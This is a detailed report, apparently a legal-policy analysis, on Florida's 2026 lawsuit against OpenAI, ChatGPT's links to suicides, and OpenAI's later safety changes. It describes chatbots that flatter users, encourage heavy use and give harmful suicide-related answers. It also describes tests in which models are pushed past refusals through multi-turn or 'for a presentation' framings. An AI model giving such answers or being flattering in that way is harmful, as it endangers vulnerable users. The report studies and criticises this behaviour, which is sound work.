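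The study also cannot show how common dependence is, even on Character.AI. The researchers searched for posts containing words such as "addict", "obsess" and "quit", which is a sensible way to learn what overuse feels like but was bound to find people who were worried about their use.

The other study did use ChatGPT, but with adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report on the month-long OpenAI and MIT trial that Hill and Valentino-DeVries also described. The participants, whose average age was almost 40, used GPT-4o. Florida accurately reports that those who spent more time on it were lonelier, socialized less and were more dependent on chatbots. But the state does not mention their age, although it presents the result as corroborating the Drexel study of teenagers.

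In this trial, the researchers randomly assigned whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT and what kind of topic they discussed. Random assignment normally gives strong evidence of cause and effect, but participants decided how much time to spend using it, so the link with heavy use is only a correlation. Loneliness at the start also strongly predicted loneliness at the end.

The results of the randomized comparisons were less dramatic. People assigned to discuss personal subjects ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but less dependent on the chatbot. Across the whole group, loneliness fell a little during the month. The trial can't show that ChatGPT caused this drop, because it had no group that went without a chatbot, and the season or holidays could have caused it instead.

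The trial also provides little evidence about use as heavy as Raine's. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Raine's parents say he was averaging 3.7 hours a day by March 2025, about eight times as much as the trial's heaviest user.

Four of this study's 11 authors worked at OpenAI. That is the most useful fact about the study for Florida's case, but the state's lawyers overlooked it, and their complaint describes the paper only as an MIT Media Lab study. The paper is dated March 25, 2025, 17 days before Raine died, so OpenAI knew before his death that heavy use went along with emotional dependence, at least in adults.

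### "Every investigation"

In paragraph 83, the state alleges that "every investigation into adolescent use of ChatGPT" finds that ChatGPT is designed to act like a friend and then betrays vulnerable young people. This is the least defensible sentence in the passage, because Clark's results for ChatGPT were mixed and the Florida Atlantic survey did not examine any product's design. The survey's senior author, Sameer Hinduja, gave a much better summary of the evidence when he told the university that conversational AI is "not inherently dangerous" but "not yet consistently safe for young people".

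The remaining evidence is weaker. Florida quotes a chatbot's cheerful reply from a Stanford-led test, which encouraged a tester posing as a teenage girl who was hearing voices to go into the woods. The article it cites is about AI companions, and the state doesn't name the product. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, warns that agreeable chatbots may teach young people to expect friends and parents never to disagree with them. Her worry about sycophancy is reasonable, but it is a prediction. The passage on "AI addiction" comes from an article on an addiction treatment website.

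### How newer models answer questions about suicide

Later tests show that newer models still gave some dangerous answers, and that the failure rate depends heavily on who runs the test and how. In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Futurism reported that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and GPT-4o gave 52. On a test this small, the difference could be partly chance, but it is not evidence of improvement. GPT-5 was also far more likely to encourage the user to keep talking. It did so in 99% of cases, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*.

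OpenAI's own tests produced more favorable results after an update that same month. GPT-5's score rose from 0.27 to 0.93 on mental health and from 0.51 to 0.98 on emotional reliance, where 1 is perfect. Its score for withholding self-harm instructions rose less, from 0.81 to 0.89. The mental health and reliance tests did not exist when OpenAI launched the earlier version in August, so it ran them on that version later.

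In the most detailed comparison, *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues ran several published tests on three OpenAI models, repeating each prompt 100 times. One test used the Center for Countering Digital Hate's prompts, and another used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had ranked by how dangerous a direct answer would be.

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
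| Harmful answers to the center's prompts on suicide and self-harm | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| The same, after the user says it is for a presentation | 13% | 54% | 23% |
| Direct answers to questions in the "very high" risk group | 0% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Direct answers to questions in the "high" risk group | 34% | 79% | 56% |
| Unsafe answers to blunt harmful requests on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | 0% | 0% | 0% |
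| Unsafe answers when a user tries over several turns to get around refusals on suicide | 0% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

All three models refused every blunt request, and they did almost as well when a user tried to trick them. They did worst on questions that are dangerous in some circumstances and innocent in others. A company could truthfully advertise a perfect score on one test while its product failed another almost half the time. GPT-5.1, though newer, did worse than GPT-5 on most of the tests.

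Results differ widely even for the same model, so a single percentage for how often ChatGPT fails leaves out most of the uncertainty. The Center for Countering Digital Hate judged about 53% of GPT-5's answers harmful across all its topics, while Stamatis and colleagues judged 20% harmful. Their prompt sets were not identical, and they may have tested different versions of GPT-5. The center's original study used human labelers, whereas Stamatis and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

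Stamatis and several of her co-authors also have a commercial interest, because they work for Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. Ash did much better than OpenAI's models on the center's prompts. On the 30 questions, it was arguably too cautious. It directly answered only about 5% of those in the lowest risk group, which includes requests for basic statistics.

They also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash. Clinicians reviewed the ones that an automated judge had flagged but Ash's separate safety filter had missed. They found three cases in which someone at risk of self-harm didn't get crisis resources, and no such cases for people at risk of suicide. Ash did noticeably worse on the written tests. The clinicians didn't read all 20,000 conversations, so they may have missed failures, and results for Ash may not apply to ChatGPT. But if tests can exaggerate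 everyday failure rates this much, Florida cannot use the 44% from *Fake Friend* to estimate how many minors ChatGPT has put at risk.

None of these tests covered GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship model when Florida sued. Most also used OpenAI's programming interface instead of the app teenagers use.

### Do chatbots help some young people?

In the RAND survey, 91.7% of young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot found it helpful, according to AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026). The share of young people seeking such advice had risen in a year from 13.1% to 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people.

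Chatbots have an understandable appeal because they are free, private and available at night, and four in ten teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year report getting no mental health services. For a teenager with nobody else to talk to, a flawed chatbot may be better than nothing.

But young people can feel helped without getting better. AJMC cautions that the high rating may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to affirm their users. The Washington Times (2026) adds that most young people who seek this advice tell nobody, so a parent or doctor has little chance to notice bad advice.

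The evidence that chatbots improve mental health comes mainly from products built for therapy. UMass Chan Medical School points to Woebot, which reduced symptoms of depression in college students after two weeks. It also reports early signs of benefit for younger teenagers, but does not extend this to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. In November 2025, Common Sense Media rated general chatbots unacceptably risky for supporting teenagers' mental health.

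Fang and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that chatbots may help prevent suicide, and one Ash user wrote that a conversation had made an urge to self-harm go away. A single comment chosen by the product's maker is weak evidence. Still, nobody has ruled out that chatbots help more suicidal teenagers than they harm. Such a benefit would not excuse the replies that Raine received, but the possibility matters for Florida's later request to bar all minors from ChatGPT.

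### What the research can and cannot say about suicide

To find out whether ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide among minors, researchers would have to follow a very large number of young people over time and record how each one felt before using ChatGPT, what it said to them, and what happened afterwards. Comparing users with non-users would not be enough, because teenagers who are already suicidal may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. Little is known even about how young people use chatbots in ordinary life, according to *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, a study based on records of what they typed.

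The existing research is more useful for claims that don't require proof of what caused a death. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", repeated tests in which the chatbot gave dangerous answers are direct evidence that the statement was misleading, provided the tests cover the version available at the time. The tests are also relevant to what OpenAI should have warned users about.

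The Center for Countering Digital Hate published *Fake Friend* in August 2025, four months after Raine's death, so the report cannot show what OpenAI knew while he was alive. It did, however, put the company on notice about later users.

The studies can only support other evidence about a particular death. They make it more believable that the worst replies to Raine came from a recurring weakness in GPT-4o, because other people got similar replies when they deliberately tried to elicit them. The studies cannot show how those replies affected him.

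## Does the evidence show a wave of suicides?

The evidence does not show a wave of suicides. Lawsuits, police statements and published accounts link ChatGPT to at least 13 suicides worldwide between February 2025 and April 2026, including the three that Florida says the chatbot encouraged. More than 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT by October 2025. In a group that large, tens of thousands would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

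But ChatGPT could be causing or preventing hundreds of deaths a year without a visible change in national totals. The evidence is too weak to rule out either.

The phrase "wave of suicides" doesn't appear in Florida's complaint or the attorney general's press release. It may have come from news coverage of the families' lawsuits, since seven parties sued OpenAI in November 2025 alone, as PolitiFact noted. The closest Uthmeier has come is his remark about "countless cases" in Florida. In the longer quotation in Daily Citizen, he was counting self-harm, suicide, violent attacks and murder together, and he gave no figure for any of them.

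### Counting the deaths

The Florida Attorney General's Office describes the suicides of Adam Raine, Joshua Enneking and Zane Shamblin, and the murder-suicide by Stein-Erik Soelberg. Only Raine was a minor, and he lived in California. At least one other man in the complaint, Matthew Livelsberger, also killed himself. He set off an explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025. The state alleges only that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack and does not mention how he died.

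The state's broader claims add no identifiable suicides. The "several deaths in Florida" in paragraph 269 could all be from the university killings, and paragraph 296, on self-harm by Florida minors, describes no case. The best-known suicide of a Florida minor after heavy chatbot use is that of a 14-year-old boy who used Character.AI and died in February 2024. His mother sued that company.

Other lawsuits and public accounts give a longer list for ChatGPT:

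| Date of death | Who died | Who links the death to ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Woman, 29, US | Her parents, who found her chats |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine, 16, California | His parents' lawsuit; Florida |
| June 2025 | Woman, 29, US | Published accounts |
| June 2025 | Boy, 17, US | A lawsuit filed in November 2025 |
| July 2025 | Zane Shamblin, 23, Texas | His parents' lawsuit; Florida |
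| August 2025 | Joshua Enneking, 26, Florida | His mother's lawsuit; Florida |
| August 2025 | Man, 48, US | A lawsuit filed in November 2025 |
| August 2025 | Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, Connecticut | A lawsuit over his mother's killing; Florida |
| 2025 | Woman, 24, Canada | Her mother's lawsuit, filed in June 2026 |
| By early November 2025 | Man, 40, US | His mother's lawsuit, filed in January 2026 |
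| March 2026 | Two women, 18 and 20, India | Police |
| April 2026 | Mathias Habib, 15, Lebanese | His parents' lawsuit, filed in October 2026 |

The table is probably incomplete, and it leaves out deaths that were not clearly suicides, such as Sam Nelson's and that of a 35-year-old American whom police shot in April 2025. The alleged links vary a lot in strength. Police in India said the two women had looked up information with ChatGPT, which is a much weaker claim than the Shamblins' allegation of hours of encouragement. In the Canadian case, the mother blames the chatbot's design, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

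Counting lawsuits instead of deaths would make the problem look bigger. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI in October 2026, and only Habib's concerns a death. Eight states sued the company that same month, alleging that it hurt children and deceived adults, according to WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). A new state lawsuit doesn't necessarily involve new deaths, and Florida's mostly cites deaths over which families had already sued.

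Ten of the 13 people died in 2025, a pattern that could reflect either a surge followed by a decline or the way cases come to light. Few families would have thought to search a relative's chats before the Raines sued in August 2025, and the parents of the woman who died in February 2025 found her chats only five months later. Habib's parents sued about six months after he died, so more deaths from 2026 may still emerge.

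### OpenAI's estimate of suicidal conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". That is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI says a million ChatGPT users talk about suicide* (2025).

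ChatGPT has since grown to more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). By November it had 1.2 billion, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes an interview with Adam Fry, OpenAI's product lead for ChatGPT. If the share were still 0.15%, about 1.8 million people a week would now be having such conversations. But the share is more than a year old, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

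False alarms could also distort the estimate. OpenAI compares its detection system to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even when it is very accurate. Suppose 0.10% of users were planning suicide, and the system flagged nine in ten of them but also 0.06% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of all users, and two-fifths of those flagged would be false alarms. The true number would then be 800,000 people a week instead of 1.2 million. If the system missed more cases, the estimate could be too low.

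The estimate also does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since many people have such thoughts without it. In the US government's 2023 survey on drug use and health, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the previous year. That yearly share of American adults is not directly comparable to a weekly share of chatbot users, but 0.15% does not look surprisingly high beside it.

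OpenAI's number also describes what users wrote, not how ChatGPT replied. The company said an update had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. It did not publish the rate in ordinary use before or after the update. Without either rate, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how many of the 1.2 million people received a harmful answer, a figure that would be far more useful to Florida than the 1.2 million itself.

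### How many users would die by suicide anyway?

The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. Multiplying that rate by 800 million users gives 72,000 deaths a year. The US rate is higher, at about 14 per 100,000, so a calculation based on it gives more:

| Weekly users | Expected suicides a year at the world rate | Expected suicides a year at the US rate |
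| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 million (October 2025) | 72,000 | 112,000 |
| 1.2 billion (November 2026) | 108,000 | 168,000 |

These figures assume that ChatGPT has no effect, that its users are as likely to die by suicide as the general population, and that the number of users stays constant for a year. The second assumption is the least certain. Few small children use ChatGPT, and they almost never die by suicide, which would raise the expected number. Users may also differ from the general population in age, income, health or loneliness, and some of those differences could lower it. Still, no plausible correction would bring the total near ten, the number of 2025 suicides listed above.

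Many of the people in these totals would leave behind conversations about suicide even if ChatGPT were harmless. If only 1% of the 72,000 had discussed suicide with it before they died, 720 families a year could find such chats. The existence of a chat about suicide on a dead person's phone is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT contributed to the death, and the important evidence is what ChatGPT said in it.

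For the same reason, the calculation cannot clear ChatGPT in any particular case. It predicts roughly how many people in a large group will die, but not which ones, or whether a different reply would have saved one of them. The Shamblins' case rests on hours of messages to their son, and its strength would not change if ChatGPT had a tenth as many users.

The calculation also doesn't rule out a harmful effect across all users. If ChatGPT raised the risk of suicide by 1%, it would cause about 720 extra deaths a year among 800 million people, and the 13 known cases would be a tiny fraction of them. If it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent about the same number of deaths.

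### What the US and Florida figures show

US suicides did not obviously rise after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 49,500 Americans died by suicide in 2022, 49,300 in 2023 and slightly fewer than 49,000 in 2024. Among people aged 15 to 24, the rate fell from 15.2 per 100,000 in 2021 to 13.5 in 2023. The rate is roughly 2 per 100,000 among children aged 10 to 14 and is highest among people aged 85 and over, at about 23.

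This is some evidence against a large early effect, but it is of little use for judging the period that matters most. All three suicides that Florida attributes to ChatGPT's encouragement happened in 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-4o until May 2024. Other changes, such as the opening of the 988 crisis line in July 2022, could also have hidden a small rise.

Florida has roughly 3,500 suicides a year among about 23 million residents, or around 15 per 100,000. The state alleges that ChatGPT has "millions" of users in Florida. If that means three million, about 450 of them would be expected to die by suicide each year at that rate. Enneking's is the only Florida suicide that the state has linked to encouragement from ChatGPT.

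The expected number of suicides is much lower for young children, probably less than one a year among the "tens of thousands" of Florida users under 13 that the state alleges. Even two or three deaths in that group would be a serious warning, but the state describes none.

### What kind of study could find out?

A list of cases has no comparison group, however long it is. It leaves out people who used ChatGPT and died without anyone checking their chats, people who died without using it, and people who told it they were suicidal and survived.

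The most reliable study would compare users who were randomly given different versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI tests updates on some users before releasing them widely, as it did with the sycophantic version of April 2025. Researchers could check death records for the users in past tests to see whether more suicides followed one version than another. Because those tests have already taken place, nobody would need to give suicidal people a version known to be dangerous.

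At the US rate of 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, such a study would need about 12 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in risk. Detecting a doubling would take about 170,000 in each group. OpenAI has enough users for either study, but some of its tests may have been too small or too short.

A smaller study could match each person who died with several users of similar age who had written equally alarming messages but survived, and then compare ChatGPT's replies to the two groups. If the people who died had received encouragement far more often, that would be strong evidence of harm, though not proof. Someone more determined to die may push harder for a dangerous answer, so the replies could partly reflect a risk that already existed. Researchers would therefore have to compare the conversations as they stood before the first bad reply.

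Florida is unusually well placed to match suicide deaths with ChatGPT conversations, because it keeps its own death records and its lawyers can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over chat data as evidence. Matching the two would raise serious privacy problems, since most of the people involved never agreed to have their conversations read. A judge might allow it only with names removed and independent researchers in charge. But it could show how many Floridians who died by suicide had discussed it with ChatGPT, and how the chatbot responded, which neither the state nor OpenAI has published.

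## What has OpenAI changed since these deaths?

Since August 2025, OpenAI has retrained ChatGPT for conversations about suicide, introduced alerts to parents and chosen contacts, started estimating users' ages, and withdrawn GPT-4o from the app. These changes have probably made dangerous replies less common. But alerts go out only if people have signed up for them, and the most favorable numbers on ChatGPT's improvement come from OpenAI.

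Most of these changes were in place when Florida sued on June 1, 2026. The state was right that parents could not read their children's chats and that linking accounts was optional, but it overstated its claim about age checks.

| Date | Change | Who has to switch it on | Who or what it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | More careful models answer sensitive messages | Nobody | Distress that the software doesn't notice |
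| September 29, 2025 | Parental controls and alerts | A parent and the teenager | Teenagers without a linked parent |
| October 3, 2025 | Retrained default model | Nobody | Some of the hardest cases |
| December 2025 | Written rules for users under 18 | Nobody | Replies that break the rules |
| January 20, 2026 | Age prediction | Nobody | Minors it takes for adults |
| February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | Nobody | Products that other developers build on it |
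| May 7, 2026 | Trusted Contact | An adult user and the contact | Adults who never enroll, and all minors |
| May 14, 2026 | Safety notes carried between conversations | Nobody | Warning signs older than the notes |
| August 18, 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Nobody | Minors it takes for adults |

### A more careful model for sensitive messages

A week after Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI published a plan for the next 120 days, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The company said it would soon send some conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. A reasoning model works through the context before it answers. OpenAI said its tests showed that these models follow safety rules more consistently and are harder to trick.

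OpenAI was testing the system by late September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch is temporary and happens one message at a time (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Routing covers adults and teenagers, but it works only if the software detects distress, so it could miss someone who only hints at suicide. It can also treat a minor problem as a crisis. In *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today*, Barlow describes a Reddit user who mentioned that a storm had knocked over his plant. ChatGPT told him to breathe and assured him that he was safe now. One such reply is harmless, but people who keep getting them may learn to hide what they feel.

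### Parental controls and alerts

OpenAI launched parental controls on September 29, 2025, 34 days after the Raines sued. A parent and teenager can link their accounts if one sends an invitation and the other accepts. The parent can then block ChatGPT at certain hours and turn off features such as voice mode and memory. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page from the fall of 2026, memory is on by default in most places and no hours are blocked. So if a parent links the accounts and changes nothing, the memory feature that Florida blames usually stays on.

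For suicide, the alerts matter most. In OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the company describes three steps:

1. Software looks for signs that a teenager might be thinking about self-harm.
2. A small team of trained people reviews what it finds.
3. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification.

The alert includes the type of concern but none of the conversation. OpenAI has since added alerts about possible eating disorders and about accounts it closes over violence.

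This is the kind of human review that Joshua Enneking asked ChatGPT about, although at 26 he would not have qualified for it. Adam Raine would have, but only if he and a parent had linked their accounts. A teenager can refuse the invitation or unlink later, in which case OpenAI tells the parent. OpenAI sends alerts only to parents with linked accounts, which probably leaves out many families. Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* notes that parental controls, particularly on social media, don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

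### Age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on its consumer plans, including the free one, on January 20, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age they gave, how old the account is and when they are active. If the estimate is under 18 or uncertain, ChatGPT applies extra safeguards, including limits on depictions of self-harm. Adults given these safeguards by mistake can remove them by sending a selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company.

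The opposite mistake, classifying a 15-year-old as an adult, is more dangerous because the safeguards stay off and ordinarily nobody asks for ID. OpenAI's launch post gave no error rate, so outsiders could not tell how often this happens.

A family can also lose its existing protections if ChatGPT mistakenly classifies a linked teenager as 18. OpenAI then removes the teen safeguards, ends the parental link and stops the alerts. It notifies the parent, but according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the teenager can correct the error, by verifying their age. A teenager who wants more privacy has little reason to do so.

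Age prediction does even less to address Florida's claim about data from children under 13, who are below OpenAI's minimum age. As OpenAI describes it, the system only separates minors from adults, so a 10-year-old it identified as a minor would apparently get the same version as a 17-year-old.

### The end of GPT-4o in ChatGPT

OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it did so because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and newer models offered what people had liked about it. The announcement did not mention suicide or the lawsuits, so it is not an admission that GPT-4o was unsafe.

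OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to outside developers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were making their own replacements. These users may lose safeguards that OpenAI has built into the app, such as routing and alerts.

OpenAI also said users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Both did worse than GPT-5 on most of the suicide tests Stamatis and colleagues ran. The warmth and the worse results may be unrelated, but the results are a reason not to assume that each new model is safer than the last.

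### Trusted Contact, and calls to the police

Adults had no equivalent of the parental alert until May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets a user name one adult, who has to accept within a week. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short message, which, like the parental alert, includes none of the chat. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour.

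That might have been fast enough for Zane Shamblin, whose last conversation with ChatGPT lasted more than four hours, but only if he had already named someone. People who have withdrawn from friends and family seem the least likely to name anyone.

OpenAI has been vaguer about contacting the authorities. Windows Report's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes a September 2025 plan to alert law enforcement in rare emergencies involving teenagers. Later that month, OpenAI said it was still working out when to do this, for example if someone's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. On its help page from the fall of 2026, OpenAI doesn't mention alerting the authorities and tells parents to call emergency services themselves. Its Trusted Contact announcement doesn't mention alerting the authorities about adults either. If ChatGPT told a suicidal user today that it would alert the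 authorities, the user would still have no good reason to rely on that claim.

### New rules for teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec (Curry, *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, 2025). In August 2026, it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a mode that starts automatically when a user gives an age between 13 and 17 or the system estimates that they are a minor. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI says ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. ChatGPT also suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

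These rules address several of the behaviors that Florida blames, but they protect only users whom OpenAI treats as minors. Allan Brooks, Enneking and Shamblin were all adults. Rules can also fail in practice, as they seem to have in Raine's case.

### How much safer is ChatGPT?

OpenAI published its main before-and-after results on October 27, 2025. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies or advising on the approach. For suicide and self-harm, besides the 65% drop in substandard replies in real conversations, the company reported that:

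- when clinicians rated replies to difficult conversations, the new GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o;
- on an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new GPT-5 followed the rules 91% of the time, up from 77% for the August version;
- in difficult long conversations, its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable.

Failures on the automated test fell from 23% to 9%, or by about three-fifths, which is consistent with the 65% drop in real conversations. OpenAI chose hard cases for the test, so 9% is not the failure rate in everyday use. But the company wrote both the rules and the test, and clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. The 91% score therefore measures how often ChatGPT met OpenAI's own standard for a good answer, which some clinicians would dispute.

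In May 2026 OpenAI said that new training had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide and self-harm. It gave no starting rate, but a rate can rise by half only if it starts at two-thirds or lower. Before the training, then, ChatGPT failed to give the intended safe answer at least a third of the time in that test. The conversations were probably harder than those in the October test, but the October figure of "over 95% reliability" in long conversations was still too favorable on its own.

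The May update also dealt with warning signs spread across several conversations. A separate model now writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them in later chats when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time. It reported that performance in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model when Florida sued. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes.

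Outside testers have been harsher. Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers in October 2025, although it found better guardrails. Working with a Stanford laboratory, Common Sense Media (2025) reported in November that ChatGPT and three competitors had improved on explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but still consistently missed signs of other mental health conditions. A teenager whose depression or psychosis goes unnoticed may be at risk long before mentioning suicide.

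Common Sense Media then tested the new teen mode before and after the August launch, using accounts for supposed 13-year-olds linked to a parent and supposed 17-year-olds with no link (*ChatGPT for Teens*). The group rated the product an "unacceptable risk", and Bonifacic (2026) reported that the product failed in five key areas (*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

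The rating is worse than "High Risk", but it doesn't show that ChatGPT became more dangerous over the year. The 2026 assessment combined two earlier testing plans, one for the chatbot in general and one for mental health support. The group had already rated mental health support unacceptable. The group has no obvious grudge against OpenAI, which consulted it on the parental controls and quoted one of its directors calling them "a good starting point".

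### Was Florida right about age checks and parents?

In paragraphs 73 to 76 of the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office criticizes OpenAI's protections for minors. Some of its main factual claims are better supported than others.

| What the state alleges | On June 1, 2026 | In late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The free version has no "gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever" | Overstated | Overstated |
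| The paid version asks for an age but has no way to verify it | Inaccurate, though few users had to verify | The same |
| Linking a child's account to a parent's is voluntary | Accurate | Accurate |
| Parents get alerts only after linking, and only in "limited situations" | Accurate | Accurate, with more situations |
| Parents cannot see their children's conversations | Accurate | Accurate |

The word "whatsoever" in the complaint gives OpenAI an easy rebuttal, because when the state sued, OpenAI had been estimating ages for more than four months and some users could verify theirs through Persona. The state's lawyers could reply, correctly, that an estimate keeps nobody out and that a child could still sign up with a false birth date. That would have been a better allegation. They may also have had in mind the option to use ChatGPT without an account, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. Age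 prediction could do little there because it depends heavily on account history, but the complaint doesn't distinguish between use with and without an account.

The Florida Attorney General's Office also writes that ChatGPT "lacks basic controls" for notifying parents, but describes those controls two sentences later. In paragraph 76, the office calls the "lack of safeguards" reckless. A claim that the safeguards were too weak and reached too few families would fit the facts better.

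OpenAI also overstated its protections in its public response. Its spokesperson, Kayla Wood, said the company had "industry leading protections and policies", according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Wood listed the more protective version for minors, the age prediction tool, the cautious default for users of uncertain age, and "tools to monitor their kids' use of AI" for parents. Yet parental controls do not let parents "read or monitor" a teenager's conversations, according to OpenAI's help page.

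The part of the statement that NPR quoted was about minors. It did not address adults such as Enneking and Shamblin, or what ChatGPT had told anyone who died.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, but six weeks later Uthmeier asked the court to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT altogether. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that some specialists also had doubts. They wanted OpenAI to prove first that it could be trusted.

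### Should parents be able to see more?

There is a good case for not letting parents read their children's chats, though Florida treats their lack of access as a defect. Some teenagers cannot safely tell a parent that they are suicidal, for example because the parent is violent or would throw them out for being gay. If parents could read everything, these teenagers would probably stop confiding in ChatGPT and then miss its crisis referrals. Many others would do the same out of embarrassment.

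A short alert without a transcript is a reasonable compromise for most families because it warns a parent that a child may be in danger without revealing every private thought. Adam Raine told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts in two weeks, and it is hard to argue that his privacy should have outweighed sending a parent such an alert.

For a teenager in an abusive home, however, the alert could be dangerous. OpenAI says trained people review each case of self-harm before it notifies a parent, but it doesn't mention checking whether the parent is part of the problem. The teenager can avoid the risk only by not linking their account to a parent's, and then nobody gets an alert. OpenAI could help by letting minors name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor. It already offers adults a similar choice through Trusted Contact.

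### Could OpenAI have done this sooner?

The speed of the changes suggests that OpenAI could have made some of them earlier. It introduced parental controls within five weeks of the Raines' lawsuit. When it compared two versions of GPT-5 that were seven weeks apart, the later one had less than half as many failures on the company's own test. Alerting parents required no scientific breakthrough, since OpenAI already had software that could score messages for signs of self-harm while Adam was alive.

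Some of this is less damaging to OpenAI than it looks. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had started building features for families earlier that year, so the work took longer than five weeks. The routing system relied partly on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after Raine and Shamblin had died. Age prediction took until January 2026.

OpenAI's delay in adding safeguards for adults is the hardest to excuse. In August 2025, the month Enneking died, the company said that connecting users to trusted contacts was a priority, but it did not launch the feature until May 2026. Much of the system existed by September 2025, when OpenAI had reviewers and a way to send alerts to parents.

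Florida's rules of evidence may limit how the state can use these dates in court. They generally bar a plaintiff from using later safety measures to prove that a product was defective, but allow such evidence to prove feasibility if the defendant disputes it. If OpenAI argues that a safer ChatGPT was not feasible, the dates will help the state show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

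## How does the state's case relate to the families' lawsuits?

Florida's lawsuit is legally separate from the families' lawsuits against OpenAI, but the state takes much of its evidence about suicide from those suits. No family is a party to the state's case, so a win for Florida would not by itself bring any of them damages.

The families are suing in California. By December 1, 2026, one San Francisco judge was overseeing 33 lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product, an issue that comes well before whether it caused any deaths.

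### Who has sued

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, in what their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), describes as the first wrongful-death case against the company. On November 6, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed seven more suits against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that four of them concern suicides. The plaintiffs in the other three, including Allan Brooks, survived.

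| Filed | Who sued, and over whose death | Court | In the coordinated group? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 26, 2025 | Matthew and Maria Raine, over Adam, 16 | San Francisco | Yes |
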